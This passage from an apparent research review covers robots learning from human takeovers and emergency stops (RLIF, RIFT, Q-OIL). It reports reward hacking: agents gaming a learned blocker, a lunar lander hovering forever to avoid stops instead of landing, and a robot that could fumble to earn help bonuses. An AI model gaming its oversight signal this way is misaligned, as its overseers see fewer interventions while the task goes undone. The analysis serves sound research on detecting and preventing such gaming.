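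The agent was gaming a learned error signal. A person would have vetoed the behaviour, but the blocker, a model of that person, did not block it. The team spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the blocker's training labels and retrained it, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalties without vetoes, which is closer to what RLIF does. These agents never entirely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this seems to have happened because agents gradually forgot to avoid the forbidden zone and had to enter it again to relearn. A trained agent tried to enter about once in 80 games. When the team switched off further learning, this fell to about once in 330, and when the agent also always chose its most probable action, the attempts stopped. RLIF keeps all its earlier penalties in the training data, which should reduce forgetting, but Luo and colleagues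 did not test it over such long runs.

Supervisors also see fewer attempted catastrophes per hour as an agent improves. Early in the Pong training, the agent attempted a catastrophe in about one of every 166 observations, so the team needed about four hours to collect the 120 examples it used to train the blocker. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, the rate fell to about one in 100,000. Collecting 120 examples would then have taken 110 days.

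Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, trained a real car with very little feedback besides the safety driver's interventions. The car, a small electric two-seater with one camera, earned reward for its forward speed until the driver took control, so its total reward measured how far it got. On a 250-metre private road, the best version learned to follow the lane to the end in 11 attempts, or about 15 minutes. When a car just drove straight, the driver had to take over every 23 metres on average.

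The safety driver could also cancel an attempt that had ended for a reason unrelated to the car's driving, usually because somebody else wanted to use the road. Otherwise, these interruptions would have counted as the car's mistakes. Most systems that learn from faces or brain signals don't let people withdraw a reaction in this way. Kendall and colleagues expected the training signal to weaken as the car improved, because the driver would need to step in less often.

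*LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) used the same kind of signal for a small wheeled robot on pavements. A person followed the robot with a remote control and switched off its autonomous driving when it hit something or entered the street or a driveway. The data covered 17.4 km and contained 1,926 disengagements, about one every nine metres. A neural network learned to use a camera image and a planned sequence of steering commands to predict how likely each command was to end in a disengagement. The robot then compared many possible sequences, carried out the first command of the safest one and planned again.

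On 2.3 km of unfamiliar pavement, the robot using LaND travelled an average of 87.5 metres between disengagements, compared with 13.4 metres for a policy trained by behavioural cloning. Both methods used the same recordings, but behavioural cloning had to leave out the two metres around each disengagement so that the robot wouldn't learn to copy that behaviour. LaND could learn from those sections too.

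Kahn and colleagues also tested Kendall's method, which reached only 2 metres. That comparison is less informative because they had to rebuild the software and trained it on existing recordings, while Kendall's car had learned by practising.

### How the penalty reaches earlier choices

RLIF collects data much as HG-DAgger does. A person watches the robot, takes over at will and hands back control, several times in one run if necessary. The program gives a reward of −1 to the robot's last action before each takeover and 0 to every other action. RLIF needs no other description of the task. All the actions, including the person's, go into the training data, but the policy does not have to copy them. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to incur as little penalty as possible.

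Because the data mix the robot's actions with the person's, the learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning it can improve one policy using actions from another. For RLIF, Luo and colleagues used an existing off-policy algorithm, RLPD, without changing it, and added a way of labelling the data.

Suppose a car is approaching stopped traffic, and the discount factor is 0.9. The car takes three actions at full speed, and then the safety driver brakes. The third action receives the reward of −1. The second receives 0, but it leads to the penalty one step later, so its value is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. The first comes two steps before the penalty, so its value is 0.9 × (−0.9) = −0.81. If slowing down at the first step would have avoided the takeover, slowing down has a value of 0, so the car learns to prefer it.

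These values assume that after the first step it was too late to avoid the takeover. If the car could still have slowed down at the second step, the best continuation from the first action would carry no penalty, and the value of the first action would rise towards 0 as the car learned to slow down in time. The penalty therefore reaches back only as far as the choice that made the takeover unavoidable. This helps with a problem in the EMPATHIC study, where observers' facial reactions to a taxi crash did not show which earlier turn had caused it.

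The discount factor determines how far back a penalty remains noticeable. Luo and colleagues used 0.99 for a robot arm that acts ten times a second, so an action five seconds before the penalty still has a value of about −0.6.

In the braking example, RLIF should teach the car to slow down early, but this depends on how the driver behaves. The reward doesn't penalize hard braking, so if the driver trusted the car to stop at the last moment, a car that always did so would get a perfect score. The method works here because most drivers would presumably lose confidence and take over well before a crash, without waiting to find out whether the car would stop.

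### What RLIF assumes about the person

RLIF requires the person to step in more often when the robot acts badly, but it does not require them to act well themselves. To test this, Luo and colleagues simulated a person with a policy and a value function. The policy chooses the corrective actions and can be poor. The value function, Q_ref, evaluates how well the robot is doing and can be much better than the policy. This matches Knox and Stone's helicopter example, in which someone who cannot fly can still see that a crash is coming.

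In situation s, the artificial person steps in with probability

0.95 if Q_ref(s, a_person) > Q_ref(s, a_robot) + δ, and 0.05 otherwise,

where a_robot is what the robot is about to do, a_person is what the person would do instead, and δ is how large a difference the person tolerates. The artificial person therefore overlooks one bad action in 20 and interrupts one acceptable action in 20. In practice, the team found a relative threshold more effective. With typical settings, the artificial person would object if the robot's action was worth less than 97% of their own.

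Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one. The proof involves two other policies, the person's own and the one that the value function Q_ref describes, which one can think of as the person's standard of good performance. RLIF's shortfall is at most the smaller of these two policies' shortfalls, plus

δε / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and ε is how often the learned policy chooses differently from them. The matching limit for DAgger uses only the shortfall of the person's own policy.

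For example, suppose that the best possible policy scores 10, the person's standard corresponds to a score of 9, and the person can score only 4. With δ at 0.02, ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the extra term is 0.2. The theory guarantees a score of at least 8.8 for RLIF, but only 3.8 for DAgger. So the robot can become nearly as good as the person's judgement, even if the person performs much worse.

The result holds for any probability above one half, not just 0.95, because bad actions are then penalized more often than good ones, and the algorithm can detect the difference with enough data. But the proof assumes that the algorithm finds the policy with the least penalty, which no real training run can guarantee.

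The proof also assumes a stricter person than the simulation does. In the proof, the person objects whenever the robot's action is clearly worse than their standard, while in the simulation they object only when it is clearly worse than what they would have done. A clumsy person in the simulation would therefore let many mediocre actions pass, so the guarantee does not strictly cover the experiments, at least when the person is much worse than their standard.

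The team checked RLIF on a six-by-six grid, which is small enough to solve exactly. The policy learned the best route from one corner to the other using only interventions. Its value estimates differed from the true values, as expected when the reward depends only on interventions.

### Results in simulation

The main benchmarks were three simulated tasks: a robotic hand that turns a pen, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. Luo and colleagues varied how well the artificial person could do each task. They also ran a control in which takeovers came at random moments, so their timing carried no information. The table gives results for the least and most skilled person on each task. Pen scores are success rates in percent. On the other two tasks, a score of 100 matches a reference expert.

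| Task | Person's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | Best DAgger variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 79 |
| Walker | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 20 |
| Walker | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 113 |
| Hopper | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |
| Hopper | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 87 |

With a highly skilled person, copying the corrections works about as well as avoiding them, and slightly better for the walker. With an unskilled person, RLIF scores two to five times as high as the best DAgger variant.

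Luo and colleagues report that RLIF is on average two to three times better than the best DAgger variants, but their own averages show a somewhat smaller advantage. Compared with the variant that did best on each task across all skill levels, RLIF scored 1.4 times as high with the pen, 1.5 times with the walker and 2.1 times with the hopper.

The random control shows that timing matters. Averaged over skill levels, random takeovers reduced RLIF's score from 78 to 35 with the pen, from 104 to 67 with the walker and from 109 to 91 with the hopper. The hopper result is odd, because a robot should learn nothing about the task from penalties at random moments. Yet RLIF with random takeovers still scored far above the best DAgger variant, which averaged 51.

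The starting data probably explain this. Before training, the team gave each robot between 10 and 50 recorded runs from a public collection of expert performances, with every reward set to zero. Only the robot's own actions ever received penalties, so a robot that avoided penalties would have some reason to imitate the experts, even if the takeovers were random.

The recorded runs also help explain how a robot could score over 100 under a person who scored 15 or 20. They were not sufficient, since behavioural cloning from the recordings alone scored 65 with the hopper and 44 with the walker. The quality of the person's judgement also mattered. For the walker, the main results used a value function learned from an expert that scored about 110. RLIF's score with the least skilled person fell from 103 to 67 when the value function was learned from a policy that scored about 60, and to 34 when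 it was learned from one that scored about 10.

The least skilled person in the main experiment thus walked terribly but could judge walking as well as an expert. This combination may be realistic for a task such as driving a robot arm with a joystick, where people know what they want but cannot steer well. It seems less plausible where judging a movement takes much the same expertise as making it.

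Results also depend on the learning algorithm. With IQL, another method for learning from existing data, value-based interventions produced average scores of only 43 with the pen, 38 with the walker and 27 with the hopper.

### Peg insertion and cloth unfolding

Luo and colleagues then tested the method with a real seven-jointed robot arm and a human operator in place of the artificial one. In one task, the arm used cameras near its gripper to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. In the other, it had to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open. Cloth is a good test because its shape is hard to describe in a formula, which makes it hard to write a reward by hand.

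The operator held a 3D mouse, a device for steering in three dimensions. Touching it took control of the arm and marked the arm's previous action with −1. Training began with five imperfect demonstrations. After six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes including resets and pauses, the arm inserted the peg in all 20 test attempts. It unfolded the cloth in 19 of 20 attempts after seven rounds.

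These results are impressive for so little training, but with 20 attempts, the true success rates could be as low as about 83% for the peg and 75% for the cloth. The robot also has to make real mistakes while somebody watches, whereas behavioural cloning needs only recordings. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest more work on the safety of such practice.

The operator was an expert user, so the tests do not show how well RLIF would learn from the general public. Other people may time their takeovers differently from both the operator and the artificial person. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found in *Q-OIL* that people tend to step in when a robot's progress stalls, rather than in response to a single bad action.

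What the robot can learn also depends on what the person objects to. An operator who wants the peg in the hole will presumably step in when the arm moves too slowly as well as when it pushes in the wrong place. But a supervisor who stepped in only to prevent damage would never penalise an arm that stayed still, so RLIF can learn to avoid takeovers without doing the task, as Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa found in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026).

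## Avoiding the intervention without doing the task: the lunar lander experiments

An emergency stop gives a robot even less to learn from than a takeover does, because the supervisor halts the robot with a button but doesn't show it what to do instead. *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies what a robot learns from these stops when its only goal is to avoid them.

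The main test was *Lunar Lander*, a simple simulation from Gymnasium, a public collection of practice problems for learning agents. A spacecraft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and has to settle on a pad below. The program gives 100 points for a safe landing and deducts 100 for a crash. It also gives smaller rewards for approaching the pad, slowing down and staying upright, and deducts 0.3 points for each frame in which the main engine fires. A score of 200 counts as a success. The fuel never runs out, so the craft isn't forced to land.

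In one experiment, a simulated supervisor stopped the lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. The agent received only a penalty of −1 for each stop, as in RLIF, and none of the game's points. It learned to stay away from the ground, so the supervisor never stopped it and it never landed. This is a perfect score under the intervention penalty but a poor one under the game's rules, since firing the main engine for 500 frames loses 150 points and the lander never earns the landing bonus.

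The agent had some ability to land at the start because its initial policy came from imitating good landings. Nothing in the reward preserved that ability, and the agent lost it during training. Luo and colleagues' robots had more help retaining their ability, since their training data included recorded expert runs and the person's actions after each takeover, while the lander trained only on its own runs.

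### Why hovering and landing tie

Every policy produces a pattern of visits, meaning how often the lander is in each situation and what it does there. If a coin toss before each run decides which of two policies to use, the resulting pattern is the average of the two policies' patterns, and the intervention rate is the average of their rates. If the supervisor never stops either policy, the supervisor never stops any mixture of them either.

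In symbols, the pattern d gives each combination of situation s and action a a share of the visits:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The sum runs over all steps t, and the discount factor γ makes early visits count for more. If φ(s, a) is the probability that the supervisor presses the button when the lander takes action a in situation s, the expected intervention rate is

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a)

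with the sum now over all situations and actions. This is a weighted average of φ, so it is linear in d.

When there are finitely many situations and actions, the set of all possible patterns is a solid with flat sides, in far more than three dimensions. If height stands for the intervention rate, the policies with the fewest interventions form the lowest part of the solid. That part may be a corner, an edge or a whole flat side, and mathematicians call any of these a face. Training a robot to avoid interventions moves its policy to this lowest face but does not determine where on the face it ends up.

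Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on this face. A large difference means a robot could avoid interventions as well as possible and still do the task very badly.

A lander with only three basic policies makes this easier to see. The rewards here are invented.

| Policy | Intervention rate | True reward |
|---|---|---|
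| Land | 0 | 200 |
| Hover | 0 | −50 |
| Crash | 1 | −100 |

The possible patterns form a triangle with these three policies at the corners, and every other point is a mixture of them. A mixture that crashes 30% of the time has an intervention rate of 0.3. The lowest face is therefore the edge between landing and hovering, where the lander never crashes, and the gap is 200 − (−50) = 250.

If the supervisor also stopped landers that hovered, only the landing corner would have an intervention rate of zero. The gap would shrink to 0, and avoiding interventions would be the same as doing the task. If the supervisor never pressed the button, every point in the triangle would have a rate of zero, and the gap would be 300.

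A gap of 0 is desirable only if competent behaviour is among the behaviours with the lowest intervention rate. Suppose a nervous supervisor stops one good landing in ten. Landing then has an intervention rate of 0.1, and only hovering has the lowest rate. The gap is 0, but the penalty favours hovering, which is the wrong policy.

These results don't contradict the guarantee that Luo and colleagues proved for RLIF. Their proof assumes a supervisor who objects to any action clearly below a standard, and such a supervisor would stop a lander for hovering. The supervisor in the lander experiments objected only to fast descents, as someone hired to prevent damage might.

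### Staying close to an earlier policy

Most robots already have a working policy before anyone supervises them, learned from demonstrations or in simulation, or written by hand. Pronovost and colleagues use this prior policy as a second source of information about the task. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), looks for the policy π with the highest expected value of

Σ γ^t · [−φ(s_t, a_t) − ω · KL(π(s_t) ‖ π₀(s_t))]

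where π₀ is the prior policy. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the prior's, and is zero when they are identical. The weight ω sets how much that difference matters, and setting it to zero gives RLIF's objective.

The penalty for moving away from the prior amounts to a bonus for keeping the policy varied, plus a bonus of ω · log π₀(a | s) for each action, which is higher for actions the prior is more likely to take. A prior that learned from landings usually heads for the pad, so hovering requires repeatedly choosing actions that the prior is unlikely to take. When neither landing nor hovering brings interventions, this difference favours landing.

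In the main lander experiments, the penalty for departing from the prior was about 0.2 times the squared difference between the new action and the prior's preferred one, with engine settings between −1 and 1. If hovering needs a setting 0.5 away from the prior's, each step adds a penalty of 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so about 20 steps of hovering are penalized as much as one emergency stop. Braking to avoid a crash may need the same change for only ten steps, which adds a penalty of 0.5 but avoids the stop's penalty of 1. RIFT therefore corrects the prior where a stop is likely and mostly leaves it alone elsewhere.

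Earlier systems avoided the tie by rewarding progress. Kendall and colleagues rewarded distance travelled, so a parked car would have earned nothing. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) studied emergency stops for agents that also received a task reward. The stops saved practice time by ending runs from which the agent had little left to learn. RIFT is for tasks where such a reward is hard to write.

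Whether intervention penalties improve the policy depends on the supervisor. Pronovost and colleagues derive a simple condition, which is that the supervisor would stop the robot more often than they would stop an expert:

I(d_robot) > I(d_expert)

If this holds, a small amount of the penalty should bring the robot's policy closer to the expert's. A lander that often crashes meets the condition, but one that hovers does not, because both rates are zero. Once it has learned to hover, the lander therefore learns nothing from more supervision of the same kind. The result is an approximation for small changes and does not guarantee that the robot will match the expert. A supervisor who pressed the button whenever the lander was about to succeed would make the lander's policy worse.

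The prior also has to contain information that the interventions do not provide. Pronovost and colleagues trained one prior using only the intervention penalty. It landed about half the time, much like the prior trained on demonstrations, but staying close to it gave RIFT no meaningful advantage over RLIF. With a randomly initialised prior, RIFT did worse than RLIF because it stayed close to an untrained policy. Raising ω from the usual 0.001 to 100 kept the lander so close to a useful prior that it did not improve.

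No way of choosing among the tied policies works for every task. One person might want the craft to land and another might want it to hover as a camera platform. If both stop it for descending too fast, their records of stops could be identical. Any rule that used only this record would choose the same policy for both people and be wrong for at least one. RIFT chooses correctly only if the demonstrations, or whatever else produced the prior, came from the right task.

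When an emergency stop ends a run, RIFT values the last action as if the run had continued, at −1 + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the estimated value of the situation the lander had reached. A programmer might naturally treat the stop as the end of the task instead, with no future reward. The agent would then lose all the reward it could have collected in later steps, on top of the penalty. In one test, Pronovost and colleagues treated stops this way but removed the intervention penalty. The lander still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed.

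### Tests with lax and unreliable supervisors

For the main comparison, Pronovost and colleagues used a supervisor much like Luo and colleagues' artificial person. It stopped the lander whenever the value of an action fell below the value of an expert's choice by more than a set tolerance. They set the tolerance to 5, 3 and 1 to represent supervisors with low, medium and high information.

A rough calculation shows why a tolerance of 1 is so much more informative. If a good landing is worth 150 points from the current position, delaying it by one step at a discount factor of 0.99 reduces that value by about 1.5 points. A supervisor with a tolerance of 1 would therefore stop a hovering lander, while one with a tolerance of 3 or 5 would let it hover.

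With a prior that succeeded about half the time, RIFT had a higher success rate than RLIF at all three settings, and the advantage was largest with the least informative supervisor. Part of this pattern comes from the choice of thresholds, which the team based on how well RLIF performed with them. The more useful finding is that RIFT still improved on the prior when RLIF had trouble.

The same pattern appeared with two simulated walking robots, Half Cheetah and Bipedal Walker. RIFT needed a larger ω when interventions were less informative. On Half Cheetah, an ω of 0.001 worked best with an informative supervisor and 0.01 with an uninformative one. A value within a factor of ten of the best was usually good enough, which is useful because a designer can't directly measure how informative a real supervisor is.

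The supervisor that intervened on fast descents came from a separate set of experiments with simple rules. Pronovost and colleagues plotted the expert's flights and marked regions that the expert never entered, then stopped the lander whenever it entered one. RLIF avoided the stops by staying off the ground, and different training runs with the same rule produced different behaviour. RIFT usually landed, but it sometimes crashed under rules about horizontal movement, because those rules did not penalise hitting the ground too hard. Staying close to a prior fills some gaps in the supervisor's instructions, but it also preserves any faults in the prior that the supervisor does not penalise.

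In another version, the supervisor also stopped descents at speeds the expert used. RLIF again stayed in the air. RIFT still landed, but it came down much more slowly than the expert or the prior, and sometimes circled back to try again after a miss. It had learned an undemonstrated way to land that satisfied an unreasonably strict supervisor.

Real supervisors also miss errors and stop good runs. The table gives success rates in percent when Pronovost and colleagues added such mistakes. The probability of a missed stop is the chance that the supervisor fails to intervene at any given step where they should. The probability of a false stop is the chance that the supervisor interrupts a faultless run at some point.

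| Supervisor's mistakes | Probability | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 66 | 99 |
| Missed stops | 0.80 | 31 | 99 |
| Missed stops | 0.99 | 20 | 95 |
| False stops | 0.80 | 47 | 92 |
| False stops | 0.95 | 38 | 85 |
| False stops | 0.99 | 59 | 61 |

RLIF's results varied by around 20 percentage points between training runs, so its rises and falls probably mean little. Missed stops barely affected RIFT. A miss weakens the average penalty but lets the run continue, so the supervisor can still stop it at the next bad step. False stops do more damage because they end the run before the lander can practise what comes next. At the highest rate of false stops, RIFT's advantage had disappeared.

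A 95% chance of a false stop over a run of 300 steps is only about a 1% chance per step. Brain-signal detectors give false alarms much more often. The one Xu and colleagues tested on a maze wrongly flagged about 30% of correct moves. Connected to an emergency stop, it would interrupt 97% of faultless runs within ten moves. RIFT's tolerance of noise therefore does not show that it could learn from stops triggered by such a detector. A detector that recorded penalties without halting the robot would at least avoid losing data.

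Reaction time is a separate problem, because in the mathematical model the supervisor's decision depends only on the current situation and action, with no delay. RIFT can still train on late stops, since it needs only a record of when they happened, but the penalty then falls on a later action than the one that caused the stop. As in RLIF, much of the penalty still reaches the original mistake if that mistake made the stop unavoidable. If the lander had already begun to correct itself, the penalty would fall on the correction.

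All of these experiments used formulas as supervisors instead of human subjects. Most of the formulas relied on an expert's value function, which a person judging by eye does not have. Training on the lander took 2.5 million steps, and at ten steps a second a person would need almost three days to watch them without a break. A test with real people would therefore need a much faster learner or a much better prior.

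### A loophole or an incomplete instruction

The hovering lander was gaming, if gaming means improving a measured signal without improving the behaviour it is meant to measure. It reduced the supervisor's interventions to zero but got no better at landing. It did not deceive the supervisor or influence their judgement, which some agents can do. Hovering was enough to avoid the penalty, because the penalty did not depend on whether the craft landed.

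Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, distinguish an incomplete reward from a misleading one. They compare the true reward with a proxy, which is the reward the agent optimises. The pair is hackable if the proxy ranks some policy above another and the true reward ranks them the other way round. The proxy is a simplification if its ranking differs from the true one only by treating some unequal policies as equal.

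The true reward and the intervention penalty are a hackable pair because a lander can land on some attempts and crash on others. A lander that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has a true reward of 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 100 = 170 and an intervention rate of 0.1. Hovering has a true reward of −50 and an intervention rate of 0, so the penalty ranks it higher while the true reward ranks it lower. If the lander could only land every time, hover every time or crash every time, the penalty would be a simplification of the true reward. Both would rank landing and hovering above crashing, and they would differ only in that the true reward ranks landing above hovering while the penalty ranks them equally.

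Skalse and colleagues prove that this is almost inevitable. When an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or score them all equally. Any other proxy reverses the order of at least one pair of policies. This definition of hackability is strict, though, because one reversed pair is enough, even if no training run would ever encounter it.

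The reversal probably affected the lander. A learning agent lands imperfectly for most of its training, so each attempt to land risks a stop, while hovering does not. If the outcome depended only on a tie between perfect landing and hovering, one might expect some RLIF runs to end in landings. More plausibly, the risk of a stop drove the lander away from the ground before it had learned to land reliably.

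Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a less demanding definition. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on a base policy's behaviour, and say that reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy did. In one of their simulations, self-driving cars earned reward for raising the average speed of traffic. Speed was a sensible proxy for shorter journeys as long as cars drove roughly as people do. The trained cars blocked a motorway on-ramp, so traffic on the main road flowed freely while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely.

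By this definition, a lander that starts with some successful landings and ends up hovering is hacking its reward. In the three-policy example, a base policy that lands half the time and crashes otherwise has a true reward of 50, compared with −50 for hovering. Every intervention in its runs accompanies a crash, so a designer who looked only at those runs would find the intervention signal perfect. The signal's fault shows up only when a policy hovers, which the base policy never does.

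The right remedy depends on whether the supervisor ever stops good landings, and more intervention data will not solve the problem in either case. If the supervisor never stops them, the supervisor and the prior need not conflict, and even a weak preference for the prior can decide between the best policies. If the supervisor does stop some, the prior has to outweigh those stops and may outweigh justified ones too, so it would be better to correct the supervisor's rule. A designer could tell the two cases apart by showing the supervisor expert runs and counting how many the supervisor stops.

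Laidlaw and colleagues also show a weakness in the way RIFT stays close to its prior. RIFT compares action probabilities, but small changes in action can add up to a very different outcome. Suppose a throttle change of 0.1 were enough to keep the lander in the air. By the earlier formula, the penalty would be 0.002 per step, or at most 0.2 over an endless run, which is much less than the penalty for one emergency stop.

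They propose limiting how far the pattern of visits can move from the base policy's, which would penalise a lander for lingering where the prior only passes through. In a simulation of insulin dosing, limiting the change in action probabilities gave a median score of −73,400, slightly worse than the base policy's −72,600. Limiting the change in visits raised it to −47,600, and with no limit it fell to −599,000. The method also guarantees a lower bound on the change in true reward, and they prove that almost no limit based on action probabilities can do so. However, visit patterns are harder to compare, so the training program has to estimate the difference with an extra neural network.

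Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train the agent against the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation. Situations the base policy never visits can then have an arbitrarily bad reward, because no evidence rules it out. Across five simulated tasks, this gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. On the lander, this approach should discourage prolonged hovering, but it might also discourage the slow descents and second attempts that RIFT discovered, since the prior had not done those either.

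## When people really step in, and how newer robots use it

The artificial supervisors used to test RLIF and RIFT mostly judged a robot one action at a time. Real people seem to wait to step in until the robot's progress stalls. Teegavarapu and colleagues found this when they recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm.

### Eight people and a learning robot

All eight had controlled robots remotely before. Each watched through two camera views as the arm learned three tasks that involved picking up, placing or assembling objects. They could take over at any time with a 3D mouse. The 24 training runs totaled about 200,000 steps, and a person was in control for about 40,000 of them.

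The team trained an expert policy and its value function for each task to judge how well the arm was doing. Only success earned a reward, so the value of a situation depended on how many more steps the expert would need to succeed.

The value of the robot's action divided by the value of the expert's was nearly the same at takeovers as at other moments. It should have been lower at takeovers if real people judged single actions, as RLIF's artificial person does. The team then measured progress, the value of the current situation minus the value of the situation several steps earlier. Progress was lower before takeovers than at other times for every participant and every task.

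Part of the explanation is arithmetic. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action that wastes one step lowers the value by about 1%, which nobody could see on a screen. RLIF's artificial person, with its 97% threshold, would not step in unless a single action wasted more than three steps. A robot that hesitates for five seconds may never take such an action, yet anyone watching can tell that it is stuck.

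According to the study's description of its procedure, participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers told them to do this, the main finding partly repeats the instruction. The robot was also simulated, so nothing could break. Someone beside a real arm swinging towards a wine glass would presumably step in without waiting for it to stall.

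### How good the corrections were

Teegavarapu and colleagues also estimated how many steps the robot would need to finish after each human action, and divided this by the number it would need after the best action. A perfect action scores 1, and higher scores are worse. Actions averaged 1.91 in ordinary demonstrations and 3.16 in interventions. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. In 30% of takeovers, the robot was further from success when the person let go than when they took over.

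The scores may be too low. They come from a value function that learned from one expert policy, and it may undervalue good actions that this expert would never take. Still, demonstrations were scored the same way and did better. It makes sense that people do worse when they have to rescue an arm from an awkward position they didn't put it in.

People also steered the robot towards strategies that it did not ultimately use. Where they had intervened, the fully trained policy often chose a different action with a higher estimated value, although both the people and the policy succeeded about 70 to 80% of the time. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left while the robot is learning to grasp it from the right. If the robot copies the person, it may mix two methods that each work well alone.

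Some methods instead assume that the person's correction is optimal. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) train a value network to output 1 for the person's action and −1 for the robot action it replaced. On the recordings of the eight supervisors, this would reward the wrong action in 30 to 48% of corrections. Yet it worked well for a four-legged robot and a wheeled one, which learned to follow a person or avoid collisions within 15 minutes. Steering and stopping are easy for people, so their corrections are probably much closer to optimal there than for a robot hand assembling parts.

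### An artificial person who waits

Tests with real people are slow, so researchers mostly develop these algorithms with artificial ones. If the artificial person behaves unrealistically, researchers may choose the wrong algorithm. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore proposed a model based on progress. The probability that the person steps in at step t is

α if V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise,

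where V is the expert's value function, k is how many steps back the person looks, and δ is the least progress they will tolerate. The team chose k and δ to fit the recorded takeovers, which gave k = 9 and δ = −0.158, and set α at about 0.6.

The negative threshold is odd because it makes the model react when the robot has lost progress, not when it has merely stalled. A fall from 0.60 to 0.44 in nine steps is enough, equivalent to the goal moving about 30 steps further away. That is more like dropping the object than hovering over it. People may well step in for both reasons, but the fitted model mainly captures setbacks.

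The model is also poor at predicting individual takeovers. When it predicted one, it was right 17.5% of the time, and it caught 61% of the real ones. A model based on single actions was right 11% of the time and caught 45%, while random guesses at the true takeover rate scored 8% on both measures. The paper calls both the fitting and testing data "held-out", so it is unclear whether the test was fully independent. Progress predicts takeovers better than action quality does, but most of what makes a person step in at a particular moment remains unexplained.

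A model can be wrong about single moments and still be useful if it leads researchers to the right algorithm. To test this, four people supervised six learning algorithms on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs in total. The team ranked the algorithms by their final success rates and compared this ranking with the ones that the artificial people produced. They used Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

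where n is the number of algorithms and d is the difference between an algorithm's two ranks. The progress model gave exactly the same order as the real people, so ρ was 1. The single-action model and a model with randomly timed takeovers agreed less well. For instance, the single-action model made HG-DAgger, which copies corrections, look better than it was with real people.

A random ordering of six algorithms would match perfectly only once in 720 tries, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But the evidence is very limited. Swapping two neighbouring algorithms would have lowered ρ to 0.94. Two of the six were versions of the team's own method, and a third was the same method with one part removed. Two others, RLIF and HIL-SERL, failed to learn in the time allowed, so their order at the bottom may mean nothing. A test with four people and two tasks cannot show that the progress model would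 rank other algorithms correctly.

### Rewarding the steps after a takeover

The team's method, Q-OIL, uses corrections as hints about where to explore. The robot gets a reward of 1 for completing the task and a small bonus, usually 0.025, for every step a person controls. RLIF instead penalizes the step before the takeover.

A bonus for being helped is risky because it also rewards the actions that led to the takeover, which are usually the robot's mistakes. Suppose a robot arm fumbles a pen and a person then steers it for 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, those 20 bonuses are worth about 0.45 at the moment of the fumble, almost half as much as completing the task. The robot could learn to game the bonus by fumbling to get help.

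Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two value estimates, which it trains towards these targets:

Q_task(s, a) = r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

Q_opt(s, a) = r + b + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

Here r is the task reward, s′ is the next situation, a′ is what the robot would do there, and b is the bonus, which is zero unless a person is in control. The robot chooses its actions using Q_opt, the optimistic estimate. But both formulas use Q_task, which contains no bonuses, to estimate future value. The bonus therefore makes the person's actions more attractive, but not the fumble before them.

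In a simple grid world, a version with a single estimate spread the bonus to every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck before reaching its goal. In simulated arm tasks, the version with two estimates worked about equally well for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-estimate version got worse as the bonus grew. As the robot improves and people step in less often, the bonus appears in a smaller share of the training data. Q-OIL also adds a mild incentive, with a weight of 0.1, to copy corrections.

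Unlike RLIF, Q-OIL requires someone to supply a success detector. But this means a robot that merely avoids takeovers gets no reward, which removes the main incentive to hover.

When four real people supervised simulated arms, Q-OIL learned faster than the other methods and needed fewer interventions. On a real arm that put a pen in a bowl, unbuttoned a shirt and inserted a peg, its success rates were 10 to 50% higher than the comparison methods', and it needed almost 30% less human effort. Only one person supervised the real arm, and the team tested each policy on 10 to 20 attempts.

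The most ambitious test used a two-armed robot that already had a general-purpose policy. One task was to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. After training with Q-OIL, the robot succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts, compared with none for the same method without the bonus. During training, people had to take over 17 times with Q-OIL and 36 times without the bonus. In the other task, pouring coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker, the robot succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts with the bonus and 3 of 10 without. Chance could easily explain the coffee result. It is unlikely to explain the bottle result, although another training run might have turned out differently.

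Q-OIL's advantage depended on how good the corrections were. With simulated people who made no mistakes, HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest correctors, who completed the tasks themselves only 42 to 58% of the time. RLIF showed the same pattern, which suggests that robots should copy people less on tasks that people do poorly.

### Ignoring the moments before a takeover

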